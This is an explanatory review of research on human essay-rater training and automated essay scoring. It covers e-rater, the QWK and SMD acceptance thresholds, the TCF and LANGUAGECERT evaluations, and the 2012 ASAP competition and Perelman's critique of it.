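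There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, of the 64 raters who began the study, 7 did not finish and the researchers removed 12 more whose first scores did not fit the statistical model, leaving 45. Those 12 were probably among the most erratic raters, whom a real programme would most need to retrain or dismiss. Second, the study measured rater errors instead of comparing scores with an agreed standard, and Bernardin and Pence had shown that raters can make fewer of these errors and still be less accurate.

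### Consistency, agreement and accuracy

Training can change raters' consistency, agreement and accuracy. A rater is consistent if they apply the same standard from one essay to the next. Raters agree if they give the same essay the same score. They are accurate if their scores match the agreed scores. If every rater on a team always scored exactly one point too low, they would be perfectly consistent and agree perfectly, but none of their scores would be accurate. So, as the Center for Assessment notes, agreement statistics cannot establish how much rater inaccuracy there is or what type.

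*Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) found that training essay raters mainly improves consistency. Eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters on an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles, scored overlapping subsets of 60 essays before and after training. A statistical model then estimated how severe each rater was and how predictably they scored.

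Before training, the inexperienced raters tended to be more severe and less consistent than the experienced ones. After training, both differences were smaller and most raters were more consistent, but raters still differed significantly in severity. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* quotes Weigle's similar conclusion from 1994, that training "cannot make raters into duplicates of each other". The 1998 experiment had only 16 raters and no untrained group for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of training from that of practice.

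Later research supports the finding about severity. Eckes, a language-testing researcher, cites several studies in which raters still differed in severity after training, and one in which the differences lasted three years. Experience seems to have the same limits as training. According to Davis's (2014) summary of earlier work, essay raters become more consistent with themselves as they gain experience, but not necessarily with other raters.

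A stable difference in severity between raters matters less for software than erratic scoring does. It lowers exact agreement but leaves the correlation between two raters unchanged, and a testing programme that has estimated each rater's severity can correct for it statistically. Raczynski warns, however, that if a severe rater scored a particular essay correctly, an automatic adjustment would make that score wrong.

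### Online, alone or in a group

Two larger experiments compared ways to deliver training, since bringing hundreds of raters together is expensive. Wolfe and colleagues divided 120 experienced raters, all new to the rubric, into three groups of 40, matching the groups on background instead of assigning raters at random. One group trained and scored online remotely, another did so online at a scoring centre, and a trainer taught the third in person. All three used the same essays and written explanations.

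| | Online, remote | Online, at a centre | Face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hours of training | 3.4 | 4.75 | 12 |
| Correlation with the average of all other raters | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Correlation with the consensus score | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Exact agreement with the consensus score | 57% | 58% | 57% |

Only training time differed significantly. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that this is because a group has to move at the pace of its slowest member and a trainer spends time on introductions, handling paper and answering questions.

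The second row of the table can be used to estimate how close trained raters come to 0.67. The average of more than a hundred raters contains almost no random error, so a rater's correlation with it is roughly the square root of the correlation between two single raters. Squaring the figures gives a correlation between single raters of about 0.59 to 0.66. That is about twice what Diederich found, and close to the level at which two readings are enough.

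Not all of the improvement can be attributed to training. Wolfe and colleagues' raters were experienced and used a four-point scale and a rubric, while Diederich's readers had nine grades and no instructions about what to value. No untrained group scored the same 400 essays for comparison.

The raters also agreed more closely with one another than with the committee. Dividing a group's correlation with the consensus score by its correlation with the other raters estimates how closely the committee's scores matched the raters' shared view. This estimate is about 0.90 for all three groups. Some of the shortfall from 1 comes from rounding, since the consensus was a whole number from 1 to 4. The rest could come from the committee's mistakes or a habit that the raters shared.

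Raczynski ran an experiment during a practice writing test in which tenth-grade students in Georgia argued for or against online high school courses. She randomly assigned 66 raters to six groups. Three groups discussed the training essays together with a trainer, while raters in the other three worked alone and met a trainer one-on-one twice. The 62 raters who finished each scored the same 50 essays from 1 to 5 on ideas, organisation, style and conventions. Four experts had already scored these essays independently, and Raczynski kept only essays on which at least three of them agreed. Raczynski, Cohen and colleagues (2015) later published the comparison in a journal.

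Raters matched the experts on 71% of the essays for ideas, 76% for organisation, and 73% each for style and conventions. Fewer than one score in 200 was off by two points. The training methods produced about the same accuracy, but most raters who worked alone finished in six hours, while group training took nine.

Raczynski's conclusion that the methods were equally effective is a little stronger than the data support, because by Raczynski's own calculation an experiment of this size had only about a 20% chance of detecting a small difference. For ideas, the estimated difference in accuracy was close to zero, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. For conventions, raters who trained in a group were about 75% accurate, compared with 71% for the others, a difference right at the edge of statistical significance. The experiment therefore does not rule out a gain of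 four points from group training, though a programme could reasonably decide that such a gain isn't worth three more hours of everyone's time.

Raters' accuracy depended more on how hard an essay was to score than on how they had trained. When all four experts gave an essay the same score for ideas, raters who trained alone matched it 79% of the time. When one expert disagreed, they matched it only 63% of the time. Group training was no better than training alone on the disputed essays, and was slightly worse for organisation. Some essays fall between two score points, and training can at most teach raters to choose the same one. Raczynski also left out essays on which the experts split evenly, so accuracy on an ordinary set of essays would probably be lower.

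### Feedback, experience and how long the gains last

Wolfe and colleagues compared different kinds of training without an untrained group, as did Raczynski. Two experiments at ETS tested immediate feedback and included a group that did not receive it. In ordinary live scoring, raters rarely learn straight away whether a score was right, because preparing that feedback takes a lot of work. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, tested a less laborious method. A computer selects some essays from the normal pile, and a group of raters scores them and notes the reasons. Other raters then score the same essays and immediately see a summary of those scores and reasons.

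In one experiment, newly trained raters who got feedback on about a quarter of the essays they scored became more accurate than those who got none. Feedback on a structured form listing an essay's strengths and weaknesses worked at least as well as a written explanation.

This is good evidence that practice with feedback improves accuracy, but when other raters supply the correct scores, raters in training learn to score as that group does. If the group undervalues unconventional essays, newcomers will learn to undervalue them too, and they will appear to be improving.

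Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, followed new raters into live scoring. On average, the raters became more accurate with experience, though some improved more than others. Some also had an extra training session with a mentor, which raised their accuracy on calibration essays by about six percent and had a smaller effect on the essays used to monitor live scoring. The researchers used earlier training and certification results to compare these raters with similar raters who had not had the session, so the estimate depends on how well those results captured the differences between the two groups.

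Choi and Wolfe traced the difference between the two results to the calibration test. Raters who fail it don't score live essays that day, so the monitoring data come only from raters who passed. If the extra session mostly helps raters who would otherwise have failed, more will pass, but live scores will improve only a little because the programme was already excluding the weakest raters. The main benefit may be a larger supply of usable raters. This explanation also suggests that training programmes get their results partly through selection, because the tests remove people whom the teaching has not changed.

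It isn't clear how long the gains last. Raczynski's raters scored the 50 essays right after training. Wolfe and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training worked better when raters started scoring immediately, which is a good reason to calibrate at the start of every shift. The longest follow-up Raczynski describes is a 1975 experiment in which Latham, Wexley and Pursell tested people six months after training them to judge job interviews. The trained group made fewer errors than an untrained one, but the researchers compared average ratings instead of checking them against expert scores.

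The best-supported finding is that trained raters apply a standard more consistently. There is also good evidence that practice with feedback improves accuracy in the short term. There is much less evidence that training removes differences in severity between raters, or that its effects last for months without calibration and monitoring.

### Whether raters agree because they look at less

Critics of rater training have long worried that it produces agreement by narrowing what raters pay attention to. If a trainer tells raters to ignore originality and check for a thesis and three supporting points, they will agree more often, but their scores will reflect fewer qualities of the writing.

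ETS's *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments* warn against requiring a certain number of examples, or a particular way of organising an essay, for the top score. Such rules are easy to follow, but they make the test measure how many examples a student gives, or how well the student fills in a set format, instead of the quality of the student's thinking.

One reply is that untrained readers also have narrow views, as Diederich found when he identified "schools of thought" among them. Training at least puts the preference into a rubric that students can read and critics can challenge.

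Another reply, a statistical one, is that good writers tend to be good at several things, so a rater who looks at only some of them still learns something about the rest. Suppose an essay's quality is the sum of its ideas and its mechanics, each with a variance of 1, and that the two correlate at 0.5. Quality then has a variance of 3. Untrained raters consider both, but their errors have a variance of 3, so their scores correlate with one another at 0.50. Trained raters look only at mechanics, with an error variance of 0.25, and their scores correlate at 0.80. The table shows how well the average score from each kind of rater would correlate with the essay's true quality.

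| Number of raters averaged | Untrained, judging everything | Trained, judging only mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The narrow training helps when each essay has one rater and makes no difference when it has two. With ten raters per essay, the untrained raters do much better, because averaging removes their random errors but can't restore the ideas that the trained raters ignored.

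These numbers are invented, and real training is rarely so crude, but the pattern matters for automated scoring. A programme that reports one or two human scores per essay has good reason to accept some narrowing of what raters consider for the sake of consistency. Consistency helps less when the programme uses the same scores to build software, because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of essays. The software's scores will also not reflect any qualities that the raters learned to ignore.

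## The e-rater system and the rules for accepting a machine's scores

Developers of essay-scoring software have to decide how far to rely on human scores, and ETS has published a good deal about its own decisions. In 2006 two ETS researchers described a version of e-rater that relied less on human scores than earlier systems did. In 2012 three others published a framework for deciding when to accept a machine's scores, and many testing programmes still use its numerical thresholds.

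### How e-rater version 2 works

Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a system that always uses the same ten features. The first version used a statistical procedure to select, from more than 60 features, the ones that best predicted human scores.

| Features | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style | Four rates of errors or weak style per word, such as wrong verb forms or repetitive wording |
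| Organisation | How far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph plan |
| Development | The average length of the essay's parts, such as the thesis or a supporting idea |
| Vocabulary level, word length | How rare the words are, and how long |
| Two measures of prompt-specific vocabulary | How closely the essay's words match those in essays that raters gave each score |

To calculate a score, the program first standardises each feature by subtracting the feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then multiplies each result by a weight and adds the products. Finally, it rescales the totals to have the same average and spread as one human rater's scores.

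The weights can come from a regression on human scores, or experts can set them by judgement. When Attali and Burstein used regression, organisation and development carried the most weight, while the two measures of prompt-specific vocabulary together carried only 15%. Even on the GMAT's argument task, where test takers criticise a piece of flawed reasoning, more than 70% of the weight went to features unrelated to the prompt. A single set of weights for all ten testing programmes worked about as well as weights fitted to each prompt.

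E-rater's organisation feature is questionable because it rewards the kind of set format that ETS's guidelines for human scoring warn against. It gives full credit to an essay with an introduction, three main points that each have a supporting idea, and a conclusion. A fourth main point earns no extra credit. An essay that develops two points at length could satisfy a good human rater and still lose credit from e-rater.

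### Why one rater and one essay are not enough

Attali and Burstein tested e-rater on more than 25,000 essays from American schools, the GMAT and TOEFL, each scored by two trained raters. They fitted e-rater to the first rater's scores. In every programme except the GMAT argument task, e-rater's scores matched the second rater's at least as closely as the first rater's did.

Most validation studies of the time went no further than agreement with human raters, but Attali and Burstein thought this insufficient. Their best reason is that word count, which nobody would accept as a measure of writing ability, can agree with raters almost as well as another rater does. Their earlier conference paper, *Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0* (2004), reports that the number of words in an essay correlated with the average of two human scores at between 0.71 and 0.83 in the ten programmes.

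They also pointed out that agreement on one essay shows only whether two scorers give that essay similar scores. A test is supposed to measure how well someone writes in general, and people write better on some days and topics than on others.

A machine can agree with a human more closely than two humans agree with each other, although they also argued that it never can. A perfect scorer's correlation with one rater is the square root of the correlation between two raters, which is higher. In their own results for sixth-grade essays, e-rater agreed with the second rater slightly more closely than the first rater did.

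They instead compared scores across essays. Almost 2,000 of the school students had each written two essays on different prompts. If a scoring method measures something lasting about the writer, a student's score on one essay should predict the score on the other. The correlation between scores on the two essays was 0.59 for e-rater and 0.58 for the average of two human raters. A single human rater had a lower correlation than e-rater in six of the seven grades.

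The researchers then estimated how closely e-rater and the raters would agree about students if both methods were free of random error:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{MH}}{\sqrt{\rho_M\,\rho_H}}$$

Here $r_{MH}$ is the correlation between the machine's score on one essay and the human score on the other, and $\rho_M$ and $\rho_H$ are the reliabilities of the machine and human scores, 0.59 and 0.58. The estimate of 0.97 implies that $r_{MH}$ was about 0.57. E-rater's score on one essay therefore predicted the human scores on another almost as well as the human scores on the first essay did.

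This is much better evidence than agreement on a single essay, but it does not settle what e-rater measures. Any stable habit of the writer, including writing a lot, raises the correlation between two essays. Attali and Burstein say that e-rater depends very little on human scores, but in this analysis they used weights averaged from regressions on human scores, so a preference that the raters shared could have influenced both the human and the e-rater scores. The 0.97 is also less impressive beside a result that they cite. In 1979 Breland and Gaynor estimated the same kind of correlation at 0.90 between essays and a multiple-choice test of written English, which involves no writing.

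### Five areas of evidence and three thresholds

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) treats agreement with human raters as one of five areas of evidence.

| Area | What a testing programme should examine |
|---|---|
| Fit with the test's purpose | Whether the software measures the skills that the test and its rubric are about |
| Agreement with human scores | The quality of the human scores, then how closely the machine matches them |
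| Independent measures | Whether machine and human scores relate in the same way to other evidence, such as other sections of the test |
| Generalisability | Whether the results hold across tasks, prompts and versions of the test |
| Consequences | How machine scores change the final decisions, for everyone and for particular groups |

The thresholds all belong to the second area:

- The QWK between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
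- It should be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters.
- The SMD between machine and human scores should be no more than 0.15.

The second rule matters only when two raters agree with a QWK above 0.80. If their QWK is 0.90, the machine needs 0.80. If it is 0.75, the second rule would allow 0.65, but the first still requires 0.70. If two raters correlate below 0.49, not even a perfect scorer can be expected to reach the 0.70 that the first rule requires.

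Casabianca and colleagues explain that the 0.70 threshold comes from the idea that the machine should account for roughly half of the variance in the human scores, since 0.70 squared is 0.49. They describe such criteria as rules of thumb. The reasoning does not connect the threshold to how many test takers would get the wrong result.

The first and third thresholds are low enough for the word counter to meet them in most cases. If its counts are rescaled to the average and spread of the raters' scores, its SMD is zero and its QWK is about the same as its correlation with those scores. On the 2004 figures, its QWK would pass 0.70 in nearly all ten programmes when the reference is the average of two raters. Evaluators would have to reject it under the first area of the framework, by examining what it measures.

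The limit on the SMD has more practical meaning. Suppose half of the test takers would pass with human scores, and the machine's scores are 0.15 standard deviations lower on average than the human scores, which the limit allows. If scores follow a bell curve, the pass rate falls from 50% to 44%.

An average can also hide a problem that affects one group. If the machine scores a tenth of the test takers half a standard deviation too low and everyone else correctly, the overall SMD is only −0.05. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports notable differences between e-rater's average scores and human averages for some demographic groups on the GRE.

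The SMD limit is hard to guarantee when the human reference consists of only a few essays. Attali and Burstein describe how GRE test developers built a scoring model for one writing task from just five benchmark essays, setting the weights themselves. If each benchmark score has a random error of about half a point, the average of the five is typically off by 0.22 points. For the essays in the 2006 study, whose scores had a standard deviation of 1.31, that error alone would produce an SMD of 0.17. Any error that the scorers of the five essays shared would add to this.

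Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question on which the machine had a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01 but reduced the error in predicting raters' true scores by only 25%, compared with giving every answer the average score. It is hard to see how both results could describe the same scores on the same answers, because under the usual assumptions a QWK of 0.86 implies a reduction of at least 43%. The 25% figure may reflect rounding, or the difficulty of estimating true scores when only a small sample of answers has two ratings. Programmes should not reject the thresholds because of this one example.

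Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for software that complements human raters on high-stakes tests. Thresholds that are adequate when a human also scores the essay may be too low for a machine that scores alone. On the GMAT, e-rater served as a second rater beside a human. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) discusses using it as a "check score" to compare with the human one. In both arrangements, a person still reads every essay and can notice things that the software misses. Programmes now use the same statistics more widely, and the Texas Education Agency lists QWK and the standardized difference among its metrics for state tests.

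### Whose ratings count as the reference

None of the three thresholds specifies who the human raters should be. Powers, Escoffery and Duchnowski (2015) take up this gap in *Validating Automated Essay Scoring: A (Modest) Refinement of the "Gold Standard"*, where they ask whose ratings the machine is being compared with.

The reliability of the human raters can decide whether a machine passes. Suppose a machine's scores correlate with the true scores at 0.85. If the raters are carefully trained and their reliability is 0.81, the machine will correlate with a single rater at about 0.77 and pass. If their reliability is 0.50, the same machine will reach only 0.60 and fail. A developer who reports 0.60 might therefore have a better product than a competitor who reports 0.70 using more reliable raters.

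Comparing one machine's scores with those of both trained and untrained raters would also be informative. The correlation should be lower for less reliable raters, by a predictable amount. If the machine matches untrained raters better than expected from their reliability, its scores may depend on something that trained raters have learned to discount, such as length. Agreement with well-trained raters should therefore normally count for more.

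### A French certification test with up to 55 raters per essay

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the reference can matter. It applies the framework to the TCF, a French language test that people take for purposes such as French citizenship and immigration to Canada. Two raters independently place each essay on one of six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced, and a third joins if they differ by more than one level.

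The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 27,683 essays. Most of the models combined a French language model with linguistic features such as the number of errors. The best one passed the language model's predictions and the features to a second algorithm, which chose the level. The two raters had chosen the same level for only 51% of the essays. An essay's reference level was the candidate's overall level on the test if at least one rater had also given it to the essay, and otherwise the level on which both raters agreed. The researchers removed essays that met neither condition.

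They then tested the models on a second collection of 961 essays, each scored by 9 to 55 raters. The table compares the best model and individual human raters with the reference in each collection.

| | Reference from two raters | Reference from 9 to 55 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, QWK | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Human raters, QWK | 0.91 | 0.88 and 0.89 |
| Best model, exact agreement | 60% | 67% |
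| Human raters, exact agreement | 75% | 59% and 65% |

The humans appeared to be better than the model in the collection with two raters per essay, but the model appeared to be better in the collection with many. The first result is partly circular because each rater helped set the reference used to judge that rater. On the essays where both raters agreed, their QWK was 1.00 by construction. In the second collection, each rater has much less influence on the reference. The remaining influence still slightly favours the humans, so it cannot explain the model's lead.

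The two collections also contain different mixes of essays. The first has similar numbers at each level, while the second has a mix like that of the test's real candidates, so the reference probably does not explain the whole change. Still, the change is in the direction one would expect if the two-rater scores contain a lot of random error. The results for C2 essays also fit this explanation, since the model placed only about 40% of them correctly in the first collection and did far better in the second. Wilkens and colleagues suggest that raters find C2 hard to judge consistently, perhaps because its official description is vague.

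The model does very well by the framework's standards, with a QWK far above 0.70. Wilkens and colleagues found no bias by gender, language or type of task in the larger reference collection. However, they had no other scores for the candidates, so they could not compare the model's scores with independent measures, and their metrics do not include the SMD.

The averages don't show how poorly the model scores some essays. It relies heavily on spelling and vocabulary errors, and it gave an A1 to some essays that raters had placed two levels higher, at B1, for their fluency and sentence structure. One candidate had consistently typed "è" in place of "e", possibly because of a keyboard problem. A native speaker could read the essay easily, but the model could not score it properly. The model also can't recognise off-topic essays. France Éducation international, which runs the test, uses automated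 scoring together with human raters, partly so that people can catch such cases.

### A test owner's report on its own system

LANGUAGECERT, a company that sells English tests, evaluated its own scoring software in Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis (2025), *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System*. The data came from 2,394 people who each completed two writing tasks, scored out of 32. The researchers used the final marks from the company's normal process as the human reference. In that process, two trained examiners mark each task and a chief examiner reviews large disagreements.

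The rank correlation between machine and human scores was 0.87 on both tasks. Readers can check two of the three thresholds using the published averages and standard deviations.

| | Task 1, human | Task 1, machine | Task 2, human | Task 2, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 18.10 | 17.65 | 18.03 | 17.66 |
| Standard deviation | 6.24 | 5.37 | 6.17 | 5.35 |
| Highest score | 32 | 28 | 32 | 27 |

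The SMD is about −0.08 on the first task and −0.06 on the second, half the permitted limit or less. If the rank correlation is close to the ordinary one, the QWK is about 0.86 by Uto's approximation. The remaining threshold cannot be checked because Coniam and colleagues do not report how closely two examiners agreed before moderation.

The system passes the SMD test easily even though it gives few high marks, because the SMD compares only averages. On these figures, test takers who got 28 from the examiners on the first task would average about 25 from the machine. Even a perfect scorer would produce part of that gap, since some people with a 28 were lucky with their examiners. But the narrower spread of machine scores matters for anyone who needs a top mark. On the second task, no machine score exceeded 27.

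Coniam and colleagues also report that only about 1.5% of the machine's scores differed from the human ones by enough to require a chief examiner's review, compared with about 10% of scripts marked by two humans. They acknowledge that these figures are not directly comparable, because the machine's score is set against a moderated result. Averaging alone would make an ordinary examiner look better by this measure too. If examiners' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a limit that flags 10% of scripts when two examiners are compared will flag only about 6% when one examiner is compared with the average of two others. The machine's 1.5% is still well below 6%, so the machine probably makes fewer large errors than a single examiner, though moderation makes the exact advantage impossible to calculate.

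The company trained this version of the software on 2,232 scripts, and Coniam and colleagues do not state whether any of them came from the 2,394 test takers in the evaluation. If some did, the agreement figures are too high. The company describes the study as the first of three phases. In the second, it plans to compare the software with several independent raters, which would supply the missing figure for agreement between humans. The third phase concerns fairness to different groups of test takers.

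## The 2012 essay-scoring competition and the public essay collections that followed

Outsiders can't repeat an evaluation like LANGUAGECERT's, because the company holds the essays, the scores and the software. To compare programs fairly, researchers need human-scored essays that anyone can use. Since 2012 many have used a collection from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a competition funded by the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American charity.

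The sponsors hoped to make written tests affordable. Getting Smart's *Automated Essay Scoring Demonstrated Effective in Big Trial*, an announcement of the results, explains that many states limited their tests to multiple choice because more sophisticated tests took too long and cost too much to grade. Six state education departments supplied essays they had already scored by hand, and nine testing companies, including ETS and Pearson, ran their scoring programs on them. A separate open contest on the data-science site Kaggle attracted 201 participants, according to *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025).

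### Eight prompts and two raters

The competition used 22,029 essays. The organisers gave developers about 60% of them with scores attached and kept two test sets of about 20% each. The 12,978 essays given to developers became the public collection. Students in grades 7 to 10 wrote them in response to eight prompts, and the collection has one set of essays for each prompt.

| Set | Essays | What students wrote | How two scores became the reference score |
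|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,783 | An argument | Sum of both |
| 2 | 1,800 | An argument | First rater's score only |
| 3 | 1,726 | How the setting affects a cyclist in a text | Higher of the two |
| 4 | 1,772 | Why a story ends with a certain paragraph | Higher of the two |
| 5 | 1,805 | An answer about a text | Higher of the two |
| 6 | 1,800 | The obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building | Higher of the two |
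| 7 | 1,569 | A story about patience | Sum of both |
| 8 | 723 | A true story about laughter | A special sum, with a third reader for some essays |

The collection includes the rubric for each set and, for some sets, sample essays of the kind states use to train raters. According to its documentation, two trained raters scored each essay. Uto notes that the documentation doesn't specify whether the states drew the raters at random from a pool or used a fixed pair, and the public files don't identify the raters. Uto calculated reliability under both assumptions, and the results differed by less than 0.0001. The missing information therefore hardly matters for reliability, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know how the raters qualified or whether one was consistently severe.

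*DREsS* (2024), which introduces a collection of essays by learners of English, calls ASAP's raters "non-expert annotators". They may still have been trained, since a programme can train people who have never taught writing. But the raters of each set used one state's rubric, so both scores on an essay may reflect the same habits from that state's training.

The programs also received slightly altered versions of the students' essays. The organisers had handwritten essays transcribed, left out illegible words, removed the paragraph breaks, and replaced names and dates with placeholders such as "@PERSON". The states' raters had presumably read the originals. *MADRAG* (2026), a test of language models on sets 7 and 8, attributes about a quarter of the large errors it examined to models treating placeholders as faults in the writing.

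### How the reference score moves

Suppose an essay gets a 2 from the first rater and a 3 from the second. The rule for set 2 makes its reference score 2, while the rule for sets 3 to 6 makes it 3. A program that gives the essay a 2 is exactly right under the set 2 rule and a point too low under the other.

The higher-of-two rule also favours high scores in a way that a program can learn. If a large group of essays falls exactly between 2 and 3, so that each rater gives a 2 half the time and a 3 half the time, two raters will agree on 50% of the essays. The higher of their scores will be a 3 on 75% of them, because it is a 2 only when both raters choose 2. A program that gives all these essays a 3 will therefore match the reference score 75% of the time, without being any better than the raters at judging the essays.

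Published accounts disagree about the rules. Uto describes the reference score for sets 2 to 6 as either the lower or the higher of the two scores. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) describes the final score as the sum of the raters' scores, without distinguishing between the sets. The account in the table comes from Les Perelman's *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), a reprint of a 2013 article. Perelman, a writing scholar at MIT, was a leading critic of automated scoring.

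Perelman's figures show that the reference scores for sets 3 to 6 were almost certainly the higher of the two raters' scores. In set 3, the raters' average scores on the test essays were 1.79 and 1.73, and they disagreed on 28% of the essays. If every disagreement was by one point, taking the higher score instead of the mean adds half a point to each of those essays and raises the overall average from 1.76 to 1.90, the reported average of the reference scores. The same calculation gives 1.51 for set 4, which also matches the reported figure. For sets 5 and 6, where a few essays had larger disagreements, the result is within 0.03 of the reported figure.

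Later researchers often replace the original reference scores with their own. Uto averaged the two raters' scores for sets 2 to 6 and used a simple sum for set 8. *MADRAG* used a rounded average for each trait. Both choices are reasonable, but QWKs calculated against different targets are not strictly comparable, even when both studies use ASAP.

### Shermis and Hamner's result

Mark Shermis, dean of education at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner presented the companies' results at a conference in April 2012. They concluded that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human scores, and did so equally well for traditional essays and for answers about a text. The university claimed "virtually identical levels of accuracy" in a press release, and the news site Inside Higher Ed ran the headline "A Win for the Robo-Readers".

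Set 2 has two rows in the table because its raters gave one score for content and style and another for conventions such as grammar and spelling.

| Set | QWK between two human raters | Median QWK of the nine programs | Range of the nine programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.66–0.82 |
| 2, content and style | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62–0.74 |
| 2, conventions | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55–0.69 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.75 |
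| 4 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67–0.81 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.64–0.82 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65–0.81 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.84 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60–0.73 |

Averaged over the nine rows, QWK is 0.75 for the humans and 0.74 for the median program, so the headline was a fair summary of these numbers, though the numbers themselves may not have been fair.

### Perelman's objections and the replies

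Perelman's main objection is that the human column compares one rater with another, while the machine column compares a program with the reference score, which in most sets combines two raters' scores. A fair test would compare the program with each rater separately, and the raters with each other.

Set 2 comes closest to a fair test because the reference is the first rater's score alone, and the second rater and the programs were both measured against it. The second rater reached a QWK of 0.80 for content and style and 0.76 for conventions, and no program exceeded 0.74 on either. This is strong evidence that human raters did better on set 2. But raters who share training may also share habits, and some of the humans' advantage could come from habits that the programs didn't learn.

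On sets 1, 7 and 8, the reference is a sum of two scores, which is easier to agree with than one rater's score. The true-score model can roughly correct for this. A third rater as reliable as the first two would have correlated with the sum at about 0.78 on sets 1 and 7 and 0.68 on set 8. The median program's QWKs were 0.78, 0.77 and 0.68. So Perelman is right that the published comparison favored the programs, but after the correction they perform about as well as a human rater on these sets, not worse.

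Perelman considers the higher-of-two rule unfair because a program can learn to round up, but a human rater who doesn't know the rule can't. The rule probably matters more for exact agreement than for QWK. It raised the average reference score in sets 5 and 6 by about 0.18 above the raters' averages. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, that gap lowers QWK by less than 2%. On sets 3 and 4 the median program trailed the human raters even with this advantage. The programs did best on set 5, where their median QWK was 0.81 and the humans' was 0.74, a larger difference than rounding up can easily explain.

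Shermis and Hamner could reasonably reply that a program should predict the reference score because that is the score a state would report. That is a good reason to train a program on the reference score, but not to judge the human raters by a different measure.

One of Perelman's comparisons is unfair to the programs. He points out that two raters agreed exactly on 64% of the essays in set 1, while the best program matched the reference score on only 47%. But each rater chose one of six scores, while the reference score was the sum of the two raters' scores and could take any of eleven values. A program that missed the sum by one point, equivalent to half a point on a rater's scale, was counted as wrong. Set 7 has the same problem, with 13 possible scores for a rater and 25 for the reference.

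With nine programs, nine scores and five statistics, the study reported 405 machine figures, and a few would look impressive by chance alone. The test sets were also small, with 304 to 601 essays. A correlation of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.05 on 304 essays and ±0.035 on 601. The programs' small lead on set 6 could therefore be luck, but the ten-point gaps on set 2 are probably real. Shermis and Hamner published no significance tests. Shermis later told a reporter that the major vendors had made this a condition of taking part.

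Perelman also applied the usual minimum QWK of 0.70. The programs fell below it in 28 of 81 cases, and the human raters fell below it in one of nine. AEU NT, an Australian teachers' union, circulated a summary of Perelman's case titled *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*. The summary cites a 2016 analysis by Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang of ETS as refuting the claim that the programs matched human reliability. ETS sells scoring software, so its researchers had no obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

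### Paragraphs, reading tests and long essays

Half of the essay sets did not measure writing. The rubrics for sets 3 to 6 reward understanding of a text, and the materials for sets 5 and 6 describe them as reading tests. The scoring notes for set 6 list acceptable obstacles to docking an airship, such as flammable gas and violent winds. Perelman, who had taken only one programming class, in 1967, thought a program could easily score these answers accurately by searching for key phrases.

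The answers in sets 3 to 7 were also short, with average lengths of 99 to 173 words, less than a typed page. Jaison Morgan, one of the project's senior managers, admitted that some sets were shorter than the team had wanted, but said the team had spent three months asking every state for long essays and that the states themselves classed these answers as essays. This shows that the organisers did not deliberately choose easy tasks, but only sets 1, 2 and 8 provide evidence about scoring long essays.

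Perelman's other well-known criticism, from 2014, is that essay length may explain much of the programs' success. *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* gives the correlation between length and score in ASAP as 0.70, and cites Jeon and Strube, who found a relationship in every set but one. If the 0.70 figure pools all eight sets, it could be misleading. Set 8 has both the longest essays and a scale that runs to 60, so pooling would produce a correlation even if length made no difference within any set. But the figure is believable because it is close to what Attali and Burstein found within individual testing programmes.

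With a correlation that high, a study using ASAP should report how well length alone predicts the scores, so that readers can see what the program adds beyond length. The correlation does not prove that the commercial programs worked by counting words.

*Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* analysed a large set of essays scored by highly trained raters and found that length affected the scores even after accounting for the writers' language proficiency. Length may be part of writing skill, since a student who writes 400 words in half an hour has usually developed the argument further than one who writes 150. The raters may instead have been impressed by length itself. Agreement between a program and the raters can't show which explanation is right, because both may favour length.

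### Later collections

ASAP has separate trait scores, such as a score for organisation, only for sets 7 and 8. In 2018 Mathias and Bhattacharyya added trait scores to the other six sets and called the result ASAP++. One proficient English speaker scored each essay, so no one can calculate how reliable the new scores are. Where two raters did score traits, they agreed less than on overall scores. *MADRAG* gives QWKs between the two raters of 0.47 to 0.55 for the traits in set 8 and 0.61 for the overall score. Some of the errors in trait scores cancel out when they are added into an overall score.

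ELLIPSE is better documented. It contains 6,482 essays by English learners on 44 prompts, according to *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (2026). Each essay has an overall score and scores for cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions, on a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The collection's creators randomly assigned each essay two raters from a pool of 26 trained raters.

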